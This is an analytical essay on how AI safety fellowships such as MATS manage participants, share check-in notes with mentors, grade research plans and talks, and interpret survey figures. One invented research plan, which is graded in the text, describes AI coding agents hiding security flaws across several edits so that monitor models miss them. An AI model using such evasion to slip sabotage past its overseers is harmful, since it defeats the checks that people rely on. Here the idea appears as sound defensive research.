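In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic, tried a different arrangement with Perez's participants in the extension. Each participant had a compulsory weekly check-in with a member of MATS staff, who asked how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, whether their computing needs had changed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The staff member then summarized the answers in a weekly report to Perez.

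The questions reveal different problems. A participant may say every week that the project is going well and still name the same bottleneck three weeks in a row, which a manager who keeps notes will notice. The question about computing keeps participants from waiting days for resources that someone could have arranged in an hour. Few participants would open a meeting with Perez by criticising Perez, but here someone else routinely asks them for criticism.

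Everyone had to attend check-ins, so going to one didn't suggest that a participant was struggling. Rocket and colleagues make a similar point about the winter round, in which participants got a manager by default and so didn't have to consider how asking for help would affect their reputation.

Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished they had started sooner. But Perez had helped set up the pilot, and the retrospective does not quote any participants, who had more reason than Perez to worry about a weekly report. MATS adopted the arrangement for most of the winter round.

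The fourth question can lead to changes like the one that winter, when a mentor moved from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on the participants' request. When MATS asked mentors how much research management had improved their meetings with participants, that mentor chose "by some margin", which meant 25% to 50%.

It helped that more than one participant made the request, because a manager can then pass it on without revealing who made it. That is harder in a small stream. If a mentor has one participant and hears that "someone" finds the meetings rushed, the mentor knows who it is.

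### What the mentor hears

A manager who writes to the mentor every week is less separate from evaluation than a coach who never spoke to mentors. One mentor in the winter round liked having "a check if there's anything [my scholar] doesn't say directly to me." This helps the mentor, but a nervous participant would fear it. Another mentor could deal with small problems and dissatisfaction at the next meeting instead of noticing them much later or not at all. Yet one participant valued the manager most as "someone I can safely talk with about various dilemmas and confusions."

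Both can be right if the manager passes on some things and keeps others back, so it matters who chooses. The manager who wrote the reports to Perez used to have participants edit them before sending, so a participant could strike out a sentence. A research manager in London in 2025 described giving mentors a summary of the meeting notes with anything sensitive removed, which leaves participants relying on the manager's sense of what is sensitive. The two approaches could easily produce different reports, because a manager might consider a failed experiment ordinary news when the participant was hoping for two more days to fix it.

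Suppose a participant tells the manager that an experiment has failed for two weeks, that they have been sleeping badly since a relationship ended, and that the mentor's comments contradict each other. To help, the mentor needs to know about the experiment but not the relationship. The participant might agree to a line in the manager's note to the mentor saying that this week will be slow. The manager could phrase the complaint as a question, such as "Should the team prioritise speed or a more careful comparison?" A participant who reads the draft note can correct it, and will probably say more next week because they have seen what the manager left out.

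MATS's current public descriptions of the research manager role cover managers' contact with participants and mentors but don't specify what managers should keep confidential. MATS told participants in the autumn 2026 round that managers track their research progress with the mentors. *Research Manager* (2026), a MATS job advertisement updated in October, asks managers to comment on research directions and drafts and to help participants and mentors coordinate.

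Information also goes up through the organisation. According to another MATS job advertisement, *Senior Research Manager*, senior staff meet research managers weekly to track participants' progress. A participant might reasonably wonder whether news of a bad month could reach the people who decide on extensions. MATS did not list managers' notes among its criteria for the winter 2023–24 extension, but that doesn't guarantee that nobody would look at them.

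MATS is much clearer about who sees complaints. It offers one form that all staff can read, another that only the two executive directors can read, and a third that only the board can read. It could be as clear about check-ins with almost no extra work. At the first meeting, a manager could explain what goes to the mentor, what goes to other staff, and what they would have to report even if the participant objected, such as a danger to someone's safety. Participants could then decide what to share, knowing who might hear it.

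### What the winter surveys found

Of the 56 participants who filled in the final survey in winter 2023–24, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The table compares their answers with the previous summer's answers about Scholar Support.

| | Scholar Support, participants | Research management, participants | Research management, mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it (out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
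| Grant worth as much as the support, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Grant worth as much as the support, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | No figure | 10% | 10% |

MATS got the grant figures by asking people how large a grant they would have needed, instead of the meetings, to be equally happy. It got the hours by asking how many more productive hours they had because of the meetings. The mentors' totals and averages imply that only about 15 mentors answered these two questions.

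The median participant gained about an hour a week under both systems, over eight weeks in the summer program and ten in the winter one. The mean value of Scholar Support is higher partly because one participant put it at $40,000, a figure they confirmed was not a typo. So participants seem to have valued research management about as much as the confidential coaching. The comparison slightly favours research management, because the summer questions went only to people who had chosen to book a meeting, while nearly everyone had a manager in the winter. Mentors also benefited from research management, whereas the coaches normally had no contact with them.

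These figures are some evidence that MATS could share information with mentors without making the support worse, but not that participants were candid. Neither retrospective mentions asking participants whether they had kept anything from their coach or manager, and someone who hid a failing project from both could still have rated the meetings an 8.

The estimates also differ from each other. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 400 hours, so a gain of ten hours is 2.5%, yet the median participant also reported accomplishing 10% more. MATS described the two questions as functionally similar. Both estimates could be right if managers mainly helped people choose better tasks, which wouldn't add hours. It's at least as likely that people find such questions hard and answer with a round number.

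Participants can't observe how much they would have accomplished without a manager, so they have to guess how much the manager helped. Those who liked the manager will tend to guess high, as will those who remember the week the manager rescued but have forgotten the uneventful meetings. Self-estimates can show whether people were glad to have the support and which parts they noticed. For example, one participant realised while talking to the manager that they were almost constantly short of sleep. Another, an experienced researcher working alone, didn't need help staying on track and thought most of the meetings were a poor use of time.

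MATS also asked participants how much of their research manager's value their mentor could have provided with the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend it. Based on both answers, only 7% thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support. Mentors' answers to the same questions were fairly consistent with this. All thought they could have provided some of the value, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. These answers are better evidence than the estimates of hours, because participants and mentors have some idea of how busy the mentor was.

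Among mentors with a manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. The London manager from 2025 thought deep technical knowledge often wasn't necessary, because questions about priorities and uncertainties help even when the manager knows little about the subject. But the manager also found that challenging participants' plans took conscious effort, and warned that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead to uninformative experiments. Challenging plans is even harder for a manager who can't tell whether an experiment is informative.

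In a later hiring post, Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reported that participants thought research management helped them get 18% more done on average. Each manager works with about six participants, so at that rate a manager would add roughly the work of one more participant. Filan wrote that it was plausible but not obvious that the numbers could be taken at face value.

The grant figures suggest that a manager's support was worth less to participants and mentors than it cost. Using the winter averages, six participants and their share of the mentors would have valued that support at about $20,000. At the salaries MATS advertised for Berkeley in 2026, ten weeks of a manager's time cost between $25,000 and $35,000. But managers have other duties, pay may have been lower in 2024, and a student who would give up the meetings for $1,000 isn't counting what better safety research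 is worth to anyone else. An additional participant would also need a mentor, and the programs are short of mentors.

### Community managers

MATS employs community managers to help with problems that have little to do with research. They offer emotional support, refer people to health services, and help with conflicts, including conflicts with mentors. In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues called it essential to allow a separation between this role and evaluation. The next retrospective softened this to separating them "when appropriate."

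In winter 2023–24, 67% of participants met the community manager just once, and the median participant gained no productive hours. The total gain was 170 hours, so a few people must have benefited a lot. One said the community manager had noticed they were overworked and told them to take a break. Others never needed help but were glad to know it was there. An average is a poor way to judge such a service because most of the benefit goes to the few people who need it.

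MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026), a job advertisement, asks for someone who is comfortable with confidential information and can mediate conflicts. It also expects the community manager to discuss participants' needs with the head of the community team and to work with research managers when necessary. This is sensible if a participant needs a lighter workload for a month, but it means that the community manager may also pass on information about participants.

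In practice, the two roles overlap. One participant in the winter round was most grateful to the research manager for emotional support, especially the support given to a struggling colleague in the same stream. Avery Griffin, a former research manager at MATS, describes learning to find out within half an hour how someone is doing, including what they aren't saying. A participant may therefore tell a skilled research manager things they had meant to save for the community manager. If so, the research manager should remind them who reads the notes.

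### Managers who choose the participants

*Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* warns aspiring research managers that the job title covers quite different roles. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes a manager who acted as a sounding board on time management and the research process, while the mentor helped shape the research direction. Other programs give their managers more power.

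The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran a fellowship in Cambridge in 2023 for research on threats to humanity's survival. Its managers hired the participants, helped them refine their proposals and find mentors, and then met with each participant every week. Mentors supplied subject expertise and commented on the results, while managers tracked progress, dealt with obstacles and helped participants and mentors communicate.

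ERA's research managers spent an hour a week meeting each participant and half an hour preparing. Comments on drafts, longer discussions, office chats and messages could take up to three more hours. The London manager at MATS described spending about half an hour in meetings and an hour on follow-up per participant.

In an anonymous survey, ERA's participants rated the management highly overall and said their managers made them feel safe to raise ideas and concerns. Discussing the content of their research with managers helped somewhat, but most found discussing it with mentors considerably more useful. Some thought the managers were too junior, and one felt their manager wasn't very invested in the project. ERA points out that the people who didn't answer the survey may have been more critical.

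People felt safe with a manager who had hired them because the hiring decision was over by the time their weekly meetings began, and admitting a mistake couldn't reverse it. Having helped to choose the participants also let the manager reassure anyone who doubted that they belonged there, by pointing to the rigorous application process and saying that they had earned their place. MATS participants, in contrast, still have the extension decision ahead of them. A program that wants candour should therefore worry more about who will make the next decision about participants than about who selected them.

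GovAI, which runs fellowships on AI governance, also combines the roles. The manager described in its job advertisement, *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, coaches 10 to 15 participants per round, meeting each one weekly, and also grades applications, interviews applicants and recommends whom to accept. Someone who coaches participants knows what the work demands, which is useful when GovAI has to fill around 100 places from nearly 20,000 applications a year. But a participant who might apply for another GovAI position or programme has some reason to be careful around their coach.

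### Learning to manage the mentor

A good research manager may do things that participants should learn to do themselves. A commenter on a description of the role at MATS argued that keeping a mentor informed and asking for what you need is one of the most important soft skills in research. They suggested that managers write the reports at first and later help participants write their own.

A MATS research manager agreed that knowing how to handle a supervisor matters and said it was a main focus of the managers' own training. But participants have only about ten weeks to finish a project, and MATS exists mainly to give them research experience they couldn't easily get elsewhere, whereas they can learn to handle a supervisor in many jobs. The manager thought a workshop near the end of the program, or some time during the extension, would be better than a concentrated effort in the main phase.

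That is a fair answer for the first few weeks, when participants don't yet know what their mentor wants to hear, but it is less convincing later. Writing five lines about the week's result and the main obstacle takes perhaps 15 minutes, and participants have to work out the same things before meeting their mentor anyway. MATS managers already spend considerable time helping people prepare for those meetings. Participants could edit the manager's report in the first weeks and write it themselves from about week five, with the manager commenting on the draft. This would also give them control over what it contains.

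The manager should still ask participants privately whether they have feedback for the mentor. Even a participant who has learned to report a failed experiment clearly may be unwilling to tell the mentor that their meetings are useless, particularly in the month when the mentor decides whether to endorse the participant.

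## Grading research plans, talks and participants

Besides mentors' endorsements, MATS collects grades on participants' midterm research plans and final talks.

### The research plan and its rubric

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) required summer 2024 participants to write two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours.

Graders could give up to 100 points. The threat model, an account of how advanced AI could cause serious harm, was worth 20. Graders checked whether the participant had explained how much the work could reduce the risk, whether that was feasible, and whether other people were neglecting it. The theory of change was worth 40. For this, graders looked at how the research would reduce risk, what could go wrong (including misuse of the results), and whether the participant was open about assumptions. The last 40 points were for activities that were specific,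 achievable in the time available and tied to dates.

MATS had used the same split in winter 2023–24, when ten alumni graded the plans. Rocket and colleagues report median scores of 15, 32 and 32 on the three sections and 76 overall. The section medians add up to 79 because the person in the middle on one section usually isn't in the middle on the others. Rocket and colleagues don't report how many alumni read each plan or how closely they agreed, so a five-point gap between two plans may only mean that one grader was stricter.

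In the previous summer, plans averaged 74. Participants lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better on the activities. This is plausible when mentors shape most projects, because a participant can know what to do next week without having thought much about why the project matters.

### One plan, graded

Here is a short invented plan, written in week five of ten:

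"AI agents write much of the code at AI companies, and an agent could hide a security flaw in its work. Companies use a second model, called a monitor, to check that code. We will test whether monitors miss flaws that are spread over several edits. If they do, companies can have the monitors check related edits together. In weeks six and seven, we will build 60 coding tasks: 20 without a flaw, 20 with a flaw in one edit, and 20 with a flaw spread over five edits. In weeks eight and nine, we will run two monitors on them. In week ten, we will give a talk and post a report."

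| Section | Score | Grader's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 14 of 20 | It's clear how the harm would happen. But many people work on monitors, and you don't explain what they have left undone. |
| Theory of change | 28 of 40 | You assume that companies don't already check related edits together. Ask someone who runs a monitor. Your examples could also show an attacker how to split a flaw, so decide who gets to see them. |
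| Planned activities | 34 of 40 | I know what you'll do each week and what you'll measure. What will you do if the monitors catch everything? |

The total is 76, the same as the winter median, so the participant can see that the plan is about average. The comments list three things to do. The most important is writing to someone who runs a monitor, which the participant could do the same afternoon.

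The grader has missed a problem with the experiment. Five edits contain more code than one, so a monitor might miss more flaws because it has more to read. To check for this, the participant needs some long sets of edits with the whole flaw in one place. A mentor who works on monitors would probably notice the problem, but a grader using the rubric could easily overlook it. Most of the rubric's questions are about whether the participant has explained something, and only a few require the grader to judge whether the explanation is right. A good writer who covers every heading can therefore score well with a weak experiment.

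The comments also need to arrive in time. In 2024, MATS promised feedback on the plan by the end of the program. By then, this participant would already have run both monitors and seen what happens when they catch everything. Late comments can still improve a grant application or an extension project. But ten alumni splitting 60 plans, at half an hour per plan, would each have three hours of work, so they should be able to return the comments within a week.

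### Talks and SPAR's reports

Talks in winter 2023–24 lasted ten minutes. The audience included other participants, alumni, staff and researchers from the area. Each talk received at least four evaluations, and the average was 15. Attendees gave up to 50 points for content, 30 for the reasons behind the project and 20 for style. MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), the assignment from the previous summer, describes five levels for each criterion, from "poor" to "amazing". For example, to get the top level for reasons, a speaker had to place the project within a plausible threat model and deal directly with its risks.

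Suppose the participant with the monitors presents their results. The audience might give the talk 86 in total, with 43 for content and the comment "You showed how many flaws the monitors caught, but how often did they flag clean code?" The talk might get 25 for reasons, because the participant only briefly mentioned the danger of publishing the examples, and 18 for style, because the graphs were readable and there was time left for questions.

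The typical score was 86, which Rocket and colleagues call the median in one place and the average in another. The average in summer 2023 was also 86. If each level is worth a fifth of the points, a talk that everyone rates "good" in every respect gets 80, so most of these talks fell between "good" and "amazing". Having 15 raters evens out individual quirks, but it doesn't correct the scores if everyone is being kind, and participants were grading people they had lived and worked with for weeks. They also couldn't see how many experiments a speaker had left out. The question about clean code is more useful to the speaker than the 43.

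According to SPAR's *Mentor*, a 2025 call for mentors, every project had to produce a midterm and a final report, and could also take part in a poster session. SPAR wanted both participants and mentors to have something to show for the project. For spring 2026, SPAR said instead that it required regular written reports to keep participants making steady progress. SPAR's public pages don't mention a rubric or grades, but SPAR advertises prizes for the best posters and talks at its closing event. These prizes totaled $7,000 the previous year.

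A midterm report in a three-month program leaves about six weeks to act on comments. If the monitor project were at SPAR and the team had built only 15 of its 60 tasks by then, a mentor could write, "Stop at 30 and run one monitor this week." On the final report, the mentor might write, "Put the false alarms in the summary, because nobody will use a monitor that flags everything." Neither comment needs a score, but if there is no rubric, a busy mentor can approve a report without checking whether the team has a theory of change.

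### Feedback that also counts

MATS intended the grades on research plans as constructive feedback but also considered them when deciding on extensions. In winter 2023–24, it accepted 36 of the 50 extension applicants and had yet to decide on two when it published its retrospective.

The grade probably mattered mainly in close cases. Rocket and colleagues write that plan grades informed these decisions "occasionally", and MATS said in an older set of answers to applicants that its executive team usually deferred to the mentor. But participants can't know whether their own case will be close, and the 2024 assignment warned them to assume that their mentor would read the plan and take it into account.

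The rubric makes candour safer by giving participants points for naming ways the project could fail and assumptions that might be wrong. They therefore have less reason to hide a plan's weaknesses than to hide a bad week from their mentor. But MATS also modelled the plan on a grant application and wanted participants to learn to explain their research "persuasively and tactfully" to funders. Someone writing for a funder will choose which weaknesses to mention. For example, they'll admit that monitors might catch everything, but perhaps not that they have spent two weeks failing to get the first one to run.

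Removing the stakes has a drawback too. In summer 2023, some participants neglected the plan because they didn't want the extension or already had funding for it, and some mentors told their participants to put research first. Rocket and colleagues caution that a low grade in that round could therefore reflect a lack of effort. MATS removed only some of the pressure from that summer's talks, telling participants that scores wouldn't affect the extension but that potential funders or employers could be in the audience.

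It would be better for alumni to comment on an ungraded draft and then grade the revision, much as AI Safety Camp does with proposals from project leads. This would take more of the alumni's time, but participants could show them a half-finished plan without risking a bad grade.

According to a more recent description of the program, MATS now decides on extensions using mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review. It also now funds extensions itself. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, its latest call for applications, advertises a stipend of $7,680 a month for participants who stay on. Participants therefore have less need for a research plan that doubles as a grant application.

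### Did it help people win grants?

In winter 2023–24, many participants reused parts of their research plans when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. When the program began, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident or very confident. The fund accepted 30 of the 42 participants (71%) who applied to it for the extension. Rocket and colleagues describe the 42 as 76% of the cohort, but they are 67% of its 63 members.

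Participants also became much less likely to name grant writing as an obstacle to their careers. Rocket and colleagues credit the updated research plan, along with workshops on grant applications and theories of change. But confidence had risen almost as much in the round before the update, when 70% started out unconfident and 80% ended up confident, so the new version of the plan can't have added much.

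It is even harder to tell how much the alumni's comments helped, because participants also practised by writing the plan itself, attended a workshop run by one of the fund's grantmakers, and had help from research managers. By the end, they also had weeks of research to describe. Some may have applied for grants before receiving any comments, since MATS at one time told people who wanted the extension to secure funding midway through the program, when the plan was also due.

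Rocket and colleagues report the 71% without giving the fund's acceptance rate for similar people who hadn't been through MATS. MATS had turned away 85% of its own applicants, so those it accepted were probably more likely than most to win a grant.

MATS could have tested whether the comments helped by returning them to a random half of the participants before the grant deadline and to the other half just after it. But with 21 grant applicants in each half, the success rates would have had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Combining results from a few rounds would give a clearer answer.

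### Do plan grades agree with mentors' ratings?

MATS's 2026 analysis, *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, compared the grades from three later rounds with mentors' evaluations and with participants' publications. SRP (Scholar Research Plan) and FRP (Final Research Plan) are two names for the research plan.

This analysis is most likely a working document by someone on the staff or hired by MATS, not an official statement. It is unsigned and belongs to a set dated May 10, 2026, on a separate site that MATS's own pages don't appear to link to. The same set includes the admissions figures for summer 2026, which are clearly based on MATS data. The writer had anonymised records of applications and mentor evaluations, which an outsider would be unlikely to get, and makes recommendations for the autumn round in the first person.

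The work also gives inconsistent sample sizes for one calculation. They are 57, 67 and 55 people in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* but 37, 58 and 55 in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the summary of that part of the work. The discrepancy doesn't affect the figures on research plans, but it's a reason to treat them as a draft.

The analysis uses rank correlation, which measures how similar two orderings are. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a person's two ranks and n is the number of people. Suppose four participants rank first, second, third and fourth on their plans, but second, first, fourth and third in their mentors' ratings. Each person's two ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Identical orderings give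 1, opposite orderings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. A harsher rubric doesn't change the correlation if it is equally harsh on everyone, which is useful because MATS changed its rubric between rounds.

| Round | Participants | Plan grade and mentor's evaluation | Plan grade and having published | Plan grade and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
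| Summer 2025 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Early 2026 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The publication columns include a few more people. All the correlations are small. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.23 means that the participant with the better plan in a random pair also has the better evaluation about 58% of the time. At 0.06, it's 52%, barely above chance.

The decline that the writer describes in the correlations with mentors' evaluations is well within chance. The writer notes that the most ambitious rubric, from early 2026, had the weakest correlation. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from having a limited number of people, is about 0.12 for a group of 72 and 0.11 for a group of 86, and so about 0.16 for the difference between them. The correlation fell by 0.17, or roughly one standard error. If nothing had changed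 between the rounds, a gap at least this big would appear about 30% of the time. Teammates who submit one plan also share a grade, so there is less independent information than the number of participants suggests.

Pooling the three rounds makes more sense and gives a correlation of about 0.13, with a standard error of 0.06. Graders and mentors probably agree somewhat, but not much.

The writer suggests that graders and mentors may be judging different things, such as whether a project would reduce risk from AI and whether the participant is good at research. That fits the 2024 rubric, in which 60 of the 100 points were for the threat model and theory of change. Noise is another possible reason, because some graders and mentors are stricter than others.

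A weak correlation doesn't show that the feedback failed. If a participant with a poor plan gets good comments, fixes the plan and impresses the mentor, the correlation goes down. The publication figures are also early, at least for the last round, which had ended only a month or two before the analysis.

MATS could therefore keep the research plans without relying much on the grades, which is roughly what the writer recommends. Writing a plan makes participants think about why their project matters, even if the grade is a poor guide to how they are doing. Using that grade to help decide who gets a six-month extension is harder to justify.

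### How mentors rate participants

The writer considers mentors' evaluations a cleaner measure of how well someone did. Mentors have seen more of the work, but their ratings also have problems.

In the two rounds from 2023 and early 2024, mentors gave these average scores out of ten:

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Knowledge of the field's research agendas | 6.7 | 6.9 |
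| Research taste | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | No figure | 7.0 |
| Motivation to make AI go well | 8.9 | No figure |
| Support for the participant's research continuing | 8.1 | 8.1 |

MATS defined 5 in technical skill as average for a researcher in the area and 10 as world class. If the winter mentors applied that scale literally, they thought a typical participant, halfway through a training program, was well above the average researcher. MATS is very selective, so some participants may have been, but it's more likely that mentors didn't want to give anyone a 5.

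Mentors also use the scale differently. One said after the summer round that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Yet when rating how strongly they wanted research to continue, mentors gave 9s and 10s to 46% of that summer's projects. An 8 from a strict mentor may therefore be higher praise than a 9 from a generous one. MATS could subtract each mentor's usual score before comparing participants, though this works badly for mentors who have rated only one or two people.

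Participants in winter 2023–24 tended to rate themselves lower than their mentors did. Mentors gave their ratings halfway through the program, so Rocket and colleagues compared them with the average of each participant's self-ratings from the start and end, which is reasonable if people improve steadily. The comparison doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate, because mentors may be generous and participants may be comparing themselves with the strongest person in the office. Either way, many participants would be pleasantly surprised by their mentor's rating, and a mentor who has already filled in the form could share it quickly.

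In later rounds, the four dimensions were skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, from the same unsigned set, examines how closely these ratings vary together. It finds the weighted average of the four ratings that captures the most variation between participants. This average would capture about 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. It captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in four successive rounds, each with 76 to 106 participants. So mentors mostly gave one overall verdict, and someone who scored well on execution usually scored well on commitment to the mission too.

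The writer calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor's general impression of a participant affects every rating. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if better researchers also tend to know and care more about AI safety. MATS could distinguish the two explanations by looking at participants who had more than one evaluator. If a mentor's skill ratings match the same mentor's commitment ratings more closely than they match a second mentor's skill ratings, general impressions are strongly affecting the scores.

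The ratings may also reflect something besides an overall verdict. A second component captured 21% to 23% of the variation in every round, compared with the 10% to 13% expected if all four ratings were equally related to each other. Mentors may be distinguishing technical ability from commitment to safety, for example, though the writer warns against reading much into this with so few people.

So a participant shouldn't make much of getting a 7 for execution and an 8 for knowledge. They would learn more by asking which piece of work the mentor had in mind.

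Mentors' forecasts are easier to check than their scores. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors what each participant could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors thought 43 of the 56 participants they evaluated could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and nine could found a new research organisation. Not everyone will have tried, but MATS tracks its alumni's publications, so it could look up how many of the 43 wrote such a paper and show each mentor how their guesses turned out.

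## What participants say helped or discouraged them

Participants rate their mentors about as generously as mentors rate them. In winter 2023–24, they gave their mentors an average of 8.1 out of 10, according to Rocket and colleagues. Participants' written comments are more useful than the score, because a mentor can earn an 8 by being pleasant. Participants complain far more often about mentors who did too little than about harsh mentors, but hardly anyone asked them about harshness.

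### How much of the value comes from mentors

Mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS for 38% of that winter's participants. Peers came second, at about 31%. The previous summer, 61% of participants said that at least half of the program's value had come from their mentor.

MATS alumni credit their peers slightly more often than their mentors. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds and got 72 replies. Of those who replied, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. MATS worded the question differently in each survey, so we can't use these figures to tell whether mentors have become less important.

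Rocket and colleagues noticed that many participants who gave their mentor little of the credit for the program's value still rated the mentor highly, because they had also gained a lot from their peers and from other researchers in Berkeley. Two comments from summer 2023 praise a mentor in almost identical words, for help with everything from linear algebra to the dangers of publishing sensitive results, but one credits the mentor with 65% of the program's value and the other with 40%. People who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organisation gave mentors more of the credit, perhaps because they already knew others in the field.

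### Attention

One participant in the winter round called their mentor brilliant and "always encouraging and supportive of my ideas," but said the mentorship had added little or no value because the mentor knew the project only at a high level. The participant enjoyed the intellectual freedom but had to get help from another participant, their research manager and peers.

Another participant had a remote mentor who, in the last two or three weeks, met them once a week for 20 to 30 minutes. The participant spent most of that time giving updates. The mentor offered emotional support and introduced them to other people, but gave almost no help with the project between meetings.

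The happiest participants describe mentors who were available all week. One mentor read a participant's updates every day, answered questions, sent new ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. If an update takes five minutes to read, reading one every working day takes 25 minutes a week, so a busy mentor could manage that part. Another participant praised a mentor for answering questions exceptionally quickly. Few published comments mention speed separately, probably because attentive mentors also tend to reply quickly.

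MATS found a similar pattern among its alumni. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their participants or less mentoring experience than the mentors who provided the most. MATS doesn't separate the effects of time and experience, so we don't know whether a new mentor with plenty of time is better than an experienced one with little.

Mentors mattered less at AI Safety Camp. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), by independent alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, draws on interviews with a sample of the camp's participants and mentors. Steiner was surprised by how little the participants valued mentorship. Unless the mentor "really put in the hours", which most understandably didn't, participants made the decisions themselves and the mentor was "an occasional shoulder angel plus useful proofreader of their final report."

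Steiner doesn't say how many people the description is based on, and interviewed nobody from the camp's 2022 edition, when mentors chose the topics. In earlier editions, teams usually picked a topic before looking for a mentor, so the mentor often had little stake in the project. The camp's coordinator broadly agreed with Steiner's description.

In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS reports that research managers were more helpful than in the main program, largely because mentors had less time for participants. But some junior participants had little experience working with managers and weren't sure how to make use of them. Participants suggested that managers contact people more often without being asked, so that nobody would "fall through the cracks."

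One participant in a nine-week fellowship wrote in *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* that weekly check-ins with their mentor were "absolutely central." The participant also sent a short document to outside experts, telling them what kind of feedback would help and that reading the document would take 15 to 20 minutes. They then discussed the experts' comments and their own reflections with the mentor, which can be a better use of a weekly hour than giving a progress update.

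### Direction and technical help

Participants most strongly praised mentors who kept them from working on the wrong thing. One participant in the winter round said their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on direction. A participant from summer 2023, who gave their mentor 70% of the credit, said much the same and also valued hearing how the mentor thought about research. Another attributed more than 90% of the program's effect to talking with their mentor, who kept "noticing slight misconceptions about various things."

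Participants are describing object-level feedback here, and they clearly like it, but it's harder to say what they learned from it. One MATS alum thought the most valuable part of the program was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers." That could mean they can now reason about the field as an expert would, or that they adopted the expert's conclusions, which would probably please them just as much. In summer 2023, MATS asked participants how much better they had become at changing their research direction independently. The average answer was 6.9 out of 10, but people who defer to a mentor may not notice that they do.

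Participants mention technical help less often, and it frequently comes from someone other than the mentor. One person in the winter round was amazed by how much software engineering they had learned from their mentor's collaborator. After summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues noted that mentors only sometimes helped with debugging or new software tools, and that coaches didn't explicitly cover these problems. During the 2024 extension, participants often had to solve technical problems by trial and error. Most saw this as a natural part of research, but others would have liked a technical mentor or someone to program with. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, also said its 2024 round needed more technical support for experiments.

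A few participants liked being left alone. At an AI Safety Camp in 2018, one participant said it was nice to feel independent instead of having the organisers manage their team. But a participant in the MATS winter round felt "mostly on my own" despite getting on well with a mentor who left the research direction open. Mentors can't tell how a participant feels about this independence without asking.

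### Tone and encouragement

Programs tend to publish comments about mentors' kindness. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, quotes a participant in its 2025 summer program whose mentor was "really kind and helpful" and introduced them to research outside the program's topics. SPAR quotes a participant whose mentor was "involved in the trenches with us from the beginning." Both participants mention something the mentor did as well as how the mentor treated them. Both organisations use these quotes to attract applicants, so they are evidence only of what a good experience looks like.

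Encouragement doesn't make up for a lack of involvement. The two winter participants with the least involved mentors both said they had received warmth or emotional support, but neither thought the mentorship had added much. A mentor who can spare only half an hour would probably help more by pointing out the project's main weakness than by offering reassurance, unless the participant is close to giving up.

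Participants also notice when their peers are too gentle. In AI Safety Camp's 2018 survey, one person liked their team but wrote that "we did not criticize each other's work enough." A participant in the MATS winter round, who would be eating dinner with their peers for another month, asked the community manager whether to be more positive or more realistic when discussing other people's projects.

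Frank feedback from peers can be very useful. One participant in summer 2023 said people talked about their research all day and quickly told each other when an approach wouldn't succeed or when they should read a particular paper. The participant guessed that this had made them about three times better at adjusting their research. Such quick feedback is believable, because a peer at the next desk can answer in a minute.

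Steiner thinks giving participants honest private feedback is one of AI Safety Camp's key jobs. Many of the people Steiner interviewed had learned more about themselves than about AI, and some had decided that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner counts as a kind of success. Steiner opposes public grades, expecting them to create bad incentives and hurt feelings for little gain. That seems right, because someone who joins to find out whether they are suited to research needs to hear about their weaknesses, and a mentor will be more candid if no employer will read the feedback.

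### Accounts of discouragement

The most discouraged person in the 2024 alumni survey called MATS slightly negative overall. They said it made them feel they "didn't have my place" in the AI safety community, and that their interest and involvement had declined. They added that the realisation might have been for the better, and that it wasn't only MATS's fault. MATS doesn't report whether anything a mentor said or failed to say contributed.

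Several people at the 2018 camp felt discouraged when they compared their work with other people's. One felt bad because others seemed to have achieved more useful things, and another felt guilty that their team didn't work as well as the rest. A third found the presentations stressful but thought the camp should keep them. An organiser could have helped the first two by telling everyone how much a typical team finishes in ten days. One participant had asked for this information before the camp.

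The clearest account of painful criticism comes from the MATS participant in Turner and Cloud's stream who often found the weekly feedback a little soul-crushing. That participant stayed and wrote a long post of advice for successors, which people who left because of harsh feedback would be less likely to do.

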